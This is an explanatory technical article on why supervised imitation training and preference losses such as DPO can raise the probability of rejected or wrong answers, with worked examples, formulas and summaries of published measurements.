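# Why imitation training on good examples also makes bad completions more likely

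## How imitation and preference training change a model's probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Its developers first train it on a huge body of writing, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it works as an assistant. The simplest kind of fine-tuning is imitation training (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), which raises the probability of example answers that somebody considers good. Preference training uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer. It belongs to a family of methods that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

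Training a model on good answers often makes a particular bad answer more likely too. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems, and sorted the solutions by whether the final number was right. They then trained the model on only the correct solutions, but the log-probability of the wrong ones also rose, and stayed close to that of the correct ones. Even so, the model's accuracy on test problems rose from 55.6% to 65.2%.

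These two results look contradictory. They aren't, but seeing why requires some care about what the probability of an answer is.

### The probability of an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point a neural network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. The model also stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary, the token unembedding. The dot product of the two is that token's score (its logit), and the softmax function converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

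$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so if one token's score goes up and the other scores stay the same, every other token's probability goes down. No finite score makes a token's probability exactly zero, so a model of this kind gives every possible text some probability, including the awful ones.

To produce an answer, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

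$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_k$ is the answer's $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities the model computes with them.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "What is 7 + 5?" and each word of the answer "It is 12" is one token. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "is" 0.8 after "It", and "12" 0.6 after "It is", the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.511 = −1.427. If "13" has probability 0.1 in the final position, the wrong answer "It is 13" has probability 0.04 and log-probability −3.219. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the answer is more likely.

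Real answers run to dozens or hundreds of tokens, so their log-probabilities are far lower. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) fine-tuned small models on good answers, and the average log-probability of those answers rose from about −130 to about −90. This corresponds to a rise in probability from roughly $10^{-56}$ to $10^{-39}$. A text with that increase is about $10^{17}$ times as likely as before, but still so unlikely that nobody will ever see the model produce it word for word. A large change in the log-probability of a long text can therefore have no visible effect of its own. It matters mainly as a sign of how the probabilities of similar texts are changing.

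### A gradient step on a good answer

Training changes the parameters so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want on some example. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, contains one entry per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction,

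$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. Fine-tuning consists of thousands of such steps on different examples.

For imitation training the loss is the negative log-probability of the example answer $y^+$ (hence its other name, negative log-likelihood or NLL):

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(x, y^+) = -\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k})$$

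The imitation loss has no term for any particular bad answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, attribute the rise in the probability of bad answers to the lack of a penalty on them while the loss raises good ones. This is correct but incomplete. It explains why the loss doesn't prevent the rise, but not what causes it, since the probability of an answer that no training step affected would stay the same.

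A training step on the good answer affects the bad one in two ways. The first arises because probabilities must sum to one. At each position of the training text, the step raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. These are the direct effects on the scores, and the change in parameters then affects other predictions too. In the example above, after "It is", the step pushes "12" up with strength 0.4 and "13" down with strength 0.1. Imitation therefore suppresses "13" at this position, but only as one of the many tokens that are not "12".

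This suppression applies directly only to alternatives at each position in the good answer. For example, training on "It is 12" directly lowers the probability of "Seven" as an opening. In the wrong answer "Seven plus five is 13", it doesn't directly lower the probability of "13", because the training text never contains the context "Seven plus five is". That probability can change only through the shared parameters. The same $\theta$ produces every probability in every context, so a step that raises one answer also shifts the scores for texts that the step never used.

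Ren and Sutherland illustrate the effect of shared parameters with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training the network to label one image "4" also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images, including some 9s. They argue that learning an answer likewise raises the probability of other answers the model treats as similar, while the sum-to-one constraint lowers the probability of everything else. Both effects act on a given bad answer at once, so whether its probability rises or falls depends on which is stronger, and the imitation loss doesn't measure that.

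### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The obvious remedy is to show the model the bad answer too and label it as bad. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In the standard procedure, the model itself writes two answers to a prompt and a person (or another model) picks the better one. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy, while answers from elsewhere, such as a public dataset written by other models or people, are called off-policy. Pang and colleagues' maths solutions were nearly all on-policy when training began. Ren and Sutherland point out that both answers in an off-policy pair are likely to be ones the model would rarely have written.

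The margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

In the toy example, the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers is −1.427 − (−3.219) = 1.792. This is the natural logarithm of 6, so the right answer is six times as likely as the wrong one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, is a way of training on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the assumption that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Next comes a question: which model would earn the most reward,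 if it also paid a cost for drifting away from a reference model? The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood after imitation training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model $\pi$ and the reward determine each other:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the cost of drifting. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi$ leaves each answer with the quantity $s(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The DPO loss depends on the difference between these quantities for the two answers, averaged over the dataset $D$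 of pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)\big]$$

The cancellation that makes DPO practical also removes information about the level of either probability. To see this, write $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's margin and regroup the terms. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

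The reference model is frozen, so $m_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed for each pair and training can change only $m_\theta$. In the loss for a single pair, the reference model only sets the margin from which improvement is measured. It does not hold each log-probability near its starting value, even though the derivation includes a penalty for drifting.

Here is what that permits, with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$:

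| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (same as the reference) | −100 | −102 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −95 | −117 | 22 | 0.127 |
| Both down | −140 | −162 | 22 | 0.127 |
| Both up | −75 | −97 | 22 | 0.127 |

The last three rows have the same loss. The DPO loss guarantees neither that the chosen answer becomes more likely nor that the rejected one becomes less likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update, intuitively, as doing both, and most people who use DPO expect it to.

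All three patterns can occur in real training. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show one training run on a summarization dataset in which both log-probabilities trend upward and another in which both trend downward, with the margin growing in each. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability while the loss improves. DPO is not the only loss that allows this. Razin and colleagues write DPO and several related losses in one general form, a function of the margin alone that decreases as the margin grows from its starting value. Any loss of that form leaves the individual log-probabilities undetermined.

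### Three quantities that can move separately

"Training made bad answers more likely" can mean at least three things. It may refer to the probability of one fixed bad text, $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. It may refer to the ratio of good to bad, which is $e^{m_\theta}$ for a given pair. Or it may refer to how often the model produces something bad when one samples from it, which is a sum over the whole set $B(x)$ of bad answers to the prompt:

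$$\text{rate of bad outputs} = \sum_{y \in B(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The toy example is enough to distinguish these. Suppose that imitation training on "It is 12" changes the model's next-token probabilities as shown in the first four rows below, and that the model is equally likely to give a wrong number however it phrases its answer.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It" as the opening | 0.5 | 0.8 |
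| "is" after "It" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "12" after "It is" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "13" after "It is" | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the text "It is 13" | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| Ratio of "It is 12" to "It is 13" | 6 | 8.75 |
| Share of sampled answers with a wrong number | 40% | 30% |

The probability of the fixed wrong text, "It is 13", has risen by almost half, although the model has improved by the other two measures. The model is now much more likely to use the phrasing "It is …", which makes "It is 13" more likely even though "13" has become less likely relative to "12". The wrong answers that lost probability mostly used other phrasings, which nobody was tracking.

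Something of this kind must have happened in the maths experiment, where the recorded wrong solutions became more likely and the model's accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points. (The accuracy figure comes from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so it is a close relative of the sampled rate and not quite the same thing.)

More worryingly, a preference loss might drive the probability of the recorded rejected answer down to almost nothing and widen the margin at every step, while the lost probability moves to other bad answers that are not in the dataset. The first two measures would improve even as the rate of bad outputs rose.

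Researchers choose which of the three measures to report partly for convenience. Computing the exact log-probability of a fixed text takes one pass through the model, and computing the margin takes two. Estimating the rate of bad outputs requires generating many samples and judging each one, and for rare harms the number of samples becomes very large. The training curves in Hong and colleagues and in Yuan and colleagues track the log-probabilities of fixed texts, whereas people using the model are affected by the rate of bad outputs.

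## Measured effects of imitation training on good and bad answers

Three papers from 2024 used the same method to measure how imitation training affects bad answers. The researchers took prompts that each had a good and a bad answer, trained a model on only the good answers, and tracked the log-probability of the bad answers during training. The model never trained on the bad answers, so any change in their probability was a side effect.

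### Rejected answers that rise with the chosen ones

Hong and colleagues ran the simplest version of this experiment as a pilot study for a new loss function. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, pairs a preferred and a less preferred reply to the same conversation. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter language model from Meta, on only the preferred replies. The log-probabilities of both kinds of reply rose together, and the less preferred replies sometimes had the higher log-probability.

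OPT-350M is a plain text predictor that nobody had yet trained as an assistant. Hong and colleagues suggest that imitation moved it towards dialogue in general, which includes the rejected replies. This is plausible, especially since Ren and Sutherland, who also used the HH-RLHF dataset, describe its rejected replies as less preferred but still reasonable. In one of their examples, somebody wants to get rid of cigarette smell in a room. The chosen reply asks what happened, and the rejected reply offers more help if the person describes the situation. Training a model to talk like an assistant should make both more likely. The pilot is therefore good evidence that imitation also makes similar replies more likely, but weak evidence about harmful ones.

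The rejected replies that became more likely than the chosen ones are harder to interpret. A text's log-probability depends on its length and wording as well as its quality, so a short, bland reply can easily be more likely than a long, excellent one. The change in log-probability during training is more informative than its level.

Maths problems give a cleaner test, because a wrong solution is wrong whatever its tone. Pang and colleagues used a public set of maths problems called GSM8K and a model 200 times the size of OPT-350M. They paired correct solutions with wrong ones to the same problem, with up to ten pairs per problem and between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs in all. They trained the model on the correct solution in each pair and tracked how likely it was to produce either one. The wrong solutions became more likely along with the correct ones.

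Training the model on the dataset's human-written solutions instead barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions in the same tracked pairs. The wrong solutions stayed close to them in probability, though the gap was slightly bigger. Test accuracy still reached 63.5%, not far below the 65.2% from training on the model's own correct solutions. The two training runs therefore had similar benefits for accuracy but quite different effects on the tracked solutions. The probability of those solutions seems to depend heavily on whether the training examples are written in the model's own style, which has little to do with whether the model solves the problems correctly.

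### How both can rise when probabilities sum to one

If the good answer and the bad answer both become more likely, some other text must become less likely. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Similar bad answer | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of good to bad | 2 | 3 |

The good answer's probability triples from 0.10 to 0.30, and the bad answer's doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. All other answers together lose the probability that these two gain. Although the bad answer becomes more likely, the ratio of good to bad improves from 2:1 to 3:1. A plot of log-probabilities would show two rising curves that slowly separate, with the good answer climbing from −2.303 to −1.204 and the bad one from −2.996 to −2.303.

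The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 only loosely constrains real answers. If a text with probability $10^{-39}$ became a trillion times as likely, all other texts combined would lose only about $10^{-27}$ in probability. A specific bad answer therefore need not become less likely when a specific good answer becomes more likely.

The table leaves out what "everything else" contains, and this determines how often the model produces something bad. Suppose two models both show exactly the changes above:

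| | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other good answers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Other bad answers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All bad answers together | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

After training, model A produces bad answers a third less often, while model B produces them twice as often. Tracking only the original pair of answers would not reveal this difference between the two models.

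### Higher accuracy with likelier wrong solutions

The maths experiment looks like model A, since accuracy went up along with the probability of the recorded wrong solutions.

Small gains on ordinary tokens can make a long wrong solution more likely even when training makes its mistake less likely. For example, a wrong solution might have 100 tokens, of which 95 are ordinary working and 5 make up the mistake. If training raises the log-probability of each ordinary token by 0.1 and lowers that of each mistaken token by 0.5, the total rises by 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. The whole solution becomes about 1,100 times as likely, although each mistaken token is only 0.61 times as likely as before in its context.

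The maths result is only a rough guide, because the tracked solutions answer problems from the training set, whereas the accuracy figures come from a separate test set. The log-probabilities of wrong solutions to the test problems, or the error rate on the training problems, would be more informative.

The accuracy figures also come from greedy decoding, which can exaggerate or hide a change in the probabilities. Suppose the correct final number in a solution is "12", and the model gives it probability 0.45 and "13" probability 0.50. If training swaps the two probabilities, greedy decoding goes from always wrong to always right, although the probability of the wrong number fell by only 0.05. The decoding method also made a large difference in this experiment. Before Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it scored 55.6% with greedy decoding and 70.7% when they sampled 32 solutions per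 problem and took the most common final answer. Neither number is the share of sampled solutions that are correct. Still, a gain of almost ten points under greedy decoding is large, and it would be surprising if the model's sampled solutions had got worse.

Pang and colleagues suspect that making wrong solutions more likely did some harm. When they trained on the same pairs with a loss that also penalizes the wrong solution, accuracy reached 73.1%. This result is consistent with imitation having helped, because it could improve accuracy by less than a better loss would. The comparison doesn't establish whether the higher probability of wrong solutions caused the shortfall, because the two losses differ in more than their effect on wrong solutions.

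### Which texts gain, and for how long

Ren and Sutherland measured a wider range of responses than just the chosen and rejected answers. They fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion), separately on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they assembled 14 kinds of response and computed the average log-probability of each kind after every 25 updates, or 100 training examples.

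The 14 kinds include the chosen and rejected answers, the model's own answer from before fine-tuning, and several rephrasings of the dataset's answers. Some of the rephrasings keep the meaning and change the wording, while others keep the format and change the meaning. Further away are fluent texts that don't answer the question, such as answers to other questions or a random sentence. One of the random sentences is "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon." Finally there are word sequences in scrambled order, which aren't language at all. The main trends under imitation were as follows:

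| Response to a training prompt | Average log-probability during training |
| --- | --- |
| Its chosen answer | Rose throughout |
| Its rejected answer | Rose at first, then fell |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answer | Rose slightly at first, then fell |
| The chosen answer to a test question | Rose at first, then fell |
| A random English sentence | Rose at first, then fell |
| The chosen answer to another training question | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
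| Scrambled words | Fell throughout |

Random sentences, such as the one about the purple cat, became more likely as replies to questions about household smells. The early rise therefore extends to ordinary English in general, not just answers, but it doesn't extend to scrambled text. The likelihood of the random sentences also began to fall sooner than that of the answers to test questions, which resemble the training answers more.

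Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise and fall to a changing balance between the upward pull on similar texts and the downward push of the sum-to-one constraint. As the model gets better at the chosen answers, the gradient shrinks and the pull weakens until the push outweighs it. This explanation is incomplete, because the same gradient supplies both pressures and they should shrink together. The direction of the gradient probably changes as well. Perhaps the early updates mostly teach the model the tone and format that the dataset shares with similar texts, and the later updates teach it the exact words of 5,000 particular answers.

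The result of such an experiment depends on when training ends. Rejected answers might become more likely in a short run, but a longer run on the same data might leave them less likely than they were at their peak. The later fall here is consistent with the other two papers, where good and rejected answers both became more likely, but it shows that imitation training doesn't always have that effect.

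The rephrasings allow a better test of whether similarity to the training text explains the effect. Ren and Sutherland used the model's answers from before fine-tuning as a baseline, and these became less likely as the model moved away from its starting point. The likelihood of rephrased chosen answers fell more slowly than this baseline, while that of rephrased rejected answers fell at about the same speed. When the researchers trained on the rejected answers instead, the pattern reversed. This is stronger evidence than the original curves because it shows that rephrasings of whichever answer the model trains on have the advantage.

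The model's own earlier answers also became less likely, which matters for how often it produces bad outputs because those answers are examples of what it wrote. A dataset's rejected answers may be texts the model would hardly ever have written, so its actual mistakes may become rarer even while the rejected answers gain probability. In the maths experiment, the model's own wrong solutions became more likely, but the training examples were also its own solutions, so right and wrong ones shared its habits of wording. Both results are consistent with bad answers gaining probability when they resemble the training text.

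Human readers can't easily tell which texts count as alike. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one text written by ChatGPT strongly raised the probability of other texts written by ChatGPT, however different their meaning. They suggest that the phrases a model uses often act as a kind of fingerprint. They also found that rephrasings that kept an answer's format usually had higher probability than ones that kept its meaning, which they take to suggest that imitation may teach format more than meaning. This second finding is weaker evidence, because the difference in probability might come partly from the texts themselves.

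When Ren and Sutherland repeated the measurements on test prompts, which the model had never seen, the upward pull was generally weaker than on training prompts. Pang and colleagues tracked wrong solutions only for training problems. If the same difference holds for maths, those solutions probably gained more than wrong solutions to the test problems did.

These curves are all averages of log-probabilities, so they give the same weight to a text the model might write as to one it never will. Suppose one bad answer has probability 0.1 and another has probability $10^{-40}$, and training halves the first and raises the second to $10^{-20}$. Their average log-probability rises by almost 23, but the chance that the model gives one of them falls by half.

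### Answers that belong to other questions

The most worrying trend in the table is that answers to other training questions steadily became more likely. The model never saw these answers paired with these prompts, and most of them make no sense as replies. Even so, they didn't become less likely later, as the rejected answers did.

Ren and Sutherland explain this by a second source of upward pressure. When a model trains on two questions, A and B, learning the answer to A slightly raises the probability of similar texts as replies to A, including the answer to B. But the model is also learning the answer to B as a reply to B, and some of that learning carries over to other prompts, including A. The carry-over continues for as long as the model trains on B, so it can outweigh the downward pressure. The model doesn't train on test questions, so their answers get no such carry-over, which would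 explain why their probability eventually declines.

They propose this as a cause of some hallucinations, which are confident false statements by a model. After fine-tuning, a model might answer one question with facts or phrases it learned for another. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), connects the idea to errors in which a model uses something outside the context where it was appropriate. For example, when asked for Python code that computes a statistic called the F1 score with the scikit-learn library, the model imports a function named "fscore", which the library doesn't contain. People use that name in casual discussions of the statistic, and the model may have carried it over from there. Ren expects the carry-over to be stronger between prompts on similar topics and suggests that more explicit prompts might reduce it.

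The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The curves show that complete answers to the wrong question become more likely, starting from probabilities so low that nobody would ever see one, but they don't count hallucinations. The explanation only works if the same thing happens to short fragments, such as a name or a date, where they have a realistic chance of appearing in an answer. Ren calls the explanation hypothetical and limits it to one type of hallucination.

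### Newer and larger models

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Llama-2-70B-Chat, came out in 2023, and the detailed study of response types used only models with fewer than three billion parameters. Ren reports consistent trends across the models tested, but lists model and dataset size as a limitation. There is no obvious reason for the basic effect to disappear in larger models, which also store everything they learn in shared parameters. But how far the effect extends, and how soon the probability of rejected answers starts to fall, could easily differ.

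A more recent paper, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), evaluated what models write instead of the log-probabilities of fixed texts. The task was to fill a gap in the middle of a piece of code without making things up. The researchers used pairs of correct and hallucinated completions to compare imitation of the correct ones with methods that train on both. Imitation alone did as well as ORPO, the loss that Hong and colleagues designed to penalize rejected answers. Their exact-match rates were within one percentage point of each other on every hallucination benchmark. DPO, trained on the same pairs, did much worse.

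The paper attributes much of this to the training data, which the researchers selected so that the hallucinated alternatives were difficult. It also notes that the correct completions are short and stop where the gap ends, which is what the task requires and what the model learns by imitation. In that setting, explicitly penalizing the recorded bad completions brought no measurable benefit. The result may not carry over to open-ended conversation, which lacks such a clear stopping point and has many more ways to go wrong.

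## Measured effects of preference losses on good and bad answers

Unlike an imitation loss, a preference loss has a term that lowers the probability of the bad answer. In many published training runs the bad answer becomes less likely, but so does the good one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes this as a tendency of DPO to take both probabilities to zero, and cites eleven earlier papers on it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives an example using the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and the HH-RLHF dialogue data. After the switch from imitation training to DPO, the chosen and rejected replies could both lose probability while the gap between them widened.

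### A definition of likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing a model before and after preference training. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be its parameters at the start and the end of training on a dataset $D$. Displacement occurred if the loss went down, so that $L(\theta_{\text{fin}}) < L(\theta_{\text{init}})$, and the average log-probability of the chosen answers went down too:

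$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

It occurred for a particular pair if that pair's chosen answer has a lower log-probability at the end than at the start.

The log-probability of an individual chosen answer can move in the opposite direction from the average. Suppose a dataset has two pairs, and the log-probabilities of their chosen answers go from −50 to −45 and from −60 to −75. The average falls from −55 to −60, so displacement occurred on the dataset, although the first chosen answer became about 150 times as likely. Long answers also tend to affect the average more, because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens.

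The inequality doesn't include the rejected answer. But if DPO reduced the loss on a pair, that pair's margin grew, so if the chosen answer's log-probability fell, the rejected answer's fell further. The definition also compares only the start and end of training, so a chosen answer that becomes more likely and then loses half of that gain doesn't count as displacement.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it more likely to answer "Yes". The fall in the chosen answer's log-probability doesn't show which kind occurred. A refusal that begins "I can't help with that" could lose the same amount of probability to one that begins "Sorry, I can't help with that"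 or to a set of dangerous instructions.

### Training curves for different losses

Yuan and colleagues compared a range of preference losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, one better than the other. They used two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in the versions that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. They didn't first fine-tune the models to imitate the chosen summaries, which matters for interpreting the results. The main patterns were as follows:

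| Loss | Difference from DPO | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | | Chosen and rejected both fell |
| R-DPO | Adjusts the required margin for the lengths of the answers | Chosen and rejected both fell |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Use other margin losses and add an imitation term for the chosen answer | Chosen rose |
| DPOP | Adds a penalty if the chosen answer drops below its reference probability | Chosen rose |
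| SPPO | Scores each answer separately instead of scoring the margin | Chosen and rejected separated, instead of moving together |

R-DPO changes the target margin, but its loss still depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference, so it's not surprising that it behaves like DPO. The losses in the third and fourth rows directly reward a higher chosen log-probability. Since these runs used the same dataset, the differences between their results are good evidence that training on those summaries doesn't have to make the chosen answers less likely.

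People want a preference loss to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The extra terms in CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPOP act only on the chosen answer, and like ordinary imitation, they could keep the probability of a similar rejected answer from falling as much.

In the two runs that Yuan and colleagues show in most detail, they measured log-probabilities on evaluation data rather than on the training pairs, so the changes extend beyond memorized examples. The chosen and rejected curves share a long-term trend and also rise and fall together from one step to the next. This suggests that the same updates move both answers and that the shared trend is not a coincidence.

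### When both answers become more likely

Both log-probabilities rose in the Mistral 7B run, especially towards the end of its 5,000 steps, but fell in the Llama 3 8B run.

The chosen answers gained probability in the Mistral run, so it isn't a case of likelihood displacement, and someone who checked only for displacement would find nothing wrong. But if the purpose of training is to make a rejected answer rarer, this outcome is worse than displacement. Suppose the chosen answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, whose log-probability rises from −25 to −15, and the rejected answer is a harmful text, whose log-probability rises from −30 to −23. The margin widens from 5 to 8, but the harmful text becomes about 1,100 times as likely as before training.

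Yuan and colleagues raise this concern about safety training, where some answers should never appear. Their own example is much milder, because a rejected TL;DR summary is usually just a worse summary. Still, the Mistral run shows that a widening margin isn't evidence that training has suppressed the rejected text.

It isn't always clear whether training should raise the probability of the chosen answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that in the original form of preference training, both answers come from a model that is still learning, and the better of two mediocre answers may not be worth making more likely. They are more confident that the probability should rise when the chosen answer comes from a much stronger model, or is a human demonstration of how to solve a maths or coding problem. In those cases a fall in its probability is harmful, at least if no equally good answer replaces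 it.

### Why some fall is expected

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should expect log-probabilities to fall under DPO. The argument uses the implicit reward of an answer, defined as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. This reward is zero at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical. It is positive if the model now gives the answer a higher probability than the reference does, and negative if it gives a lower one.

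Now draw answers from the reference model and average their implicit rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average on the left can never be positive. This means no other model can fit the reference model's own answers better, on average, than the reference model does. Any training that changes the probabilities therefore lowers the average implicit reward of those answers, even if it makes the model much better.

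Here is an invented case with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | New probability | Log of new/reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.336 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 |

Weighting the last column by the reference probabilities gives 0.168 − 0.122 − 0.139 = −0.092 (up to rounding). The average is negative, as the identity requires, but if A is the chosen answer, the chosen answer has become more likely. This is possible because the identity restricts the average over everything the reference model might write, while chosen answers are a selection from that or may come from another source.

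Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the argument to the chosen answers. Practitioners commonly train a model to imitate the chosen answers first and then use that model as the reference for DPO, as the original DPO paper recommends. If the reference has learned to write answers just like the chosen ones, an average over chosen answers is an average over the reference model's answers, so it has to fall as well.

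This step depends on how well the imitation worked. Write $p^+$ for the distribution that the chosen answers come from. A little algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p^+\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p^+\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

If the reference matches $p^+$ exactly, the first term on the right is zero and the chosen answers can only become less likely on average. If imitation training left a gap, the first term is positive, and the chosen answers can become more likely if preference training brings the model closer to $p^+$. They become less likely if it moves the model further away.

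The identity also differs from a training curve because it applies to fresh answers sampled from a distribution, while a training curve usually tracks a fixed set of recorded texts. Those texts are a tiny share of what the model could write, so it could in principle memorize them all and raise the probability of each. The identity gives only the sign of the change. The size depends on how far the model has moved, so the fact that some fall was inevitable doesn't justify a large one.

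Rafailov and colleagues tested the role of imitation by training Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR. When they fine-tuned the model on the summaries before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. When they skipped fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and that of the chosen answers stayed above zero. This is consistent with imitation training making the rejected answers more likely too. They add that DPO from a fine-tuned reference model shifts likelihood from everything in the dataset to texts outside it, which could cause overfitting.

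However, Yuan and colleagues also skipped imitation of the chosen summaries on the same dataset, and still found that both the chosen and rejected summaries became less likely under DPO. Razin and colleagues found displacement in single-prompt experiments on models without an initial imitation phase. So imitating the chosen answers first seems to make a fall in probability more likely, but the fall also has other causes.

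### Displacement in vision-language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, extended the measurements to vision-language models. They trained InternVL3, an open model, on about 320,000 preference pairs. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers with full access to the image. A weaker model wrote the rejected answers, in some cases by continuing the beginning of a chosen answer without seeing the image, so many pairs open with the same words.

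Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose early in training and then declined, with a marked drop after step 1,000. It ended at about +2, while the implicit reward of the rejected answers ended at about −25. The reference level is zero, so the chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used, +2 corresponds to a log-probability 20 higher than the reference's, which makes an answer almost 500 million times as likely. Huang and colleagues call the decline likelihood displacement, but it doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition, because the chosen answers lost only part of their earlier gain.

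The early rise is consistent with the KL argument. InternVL3 did not start out imitating GPT-4o's descriptions, so there was a gap between the reference model and the chosen answers that training could partly close.

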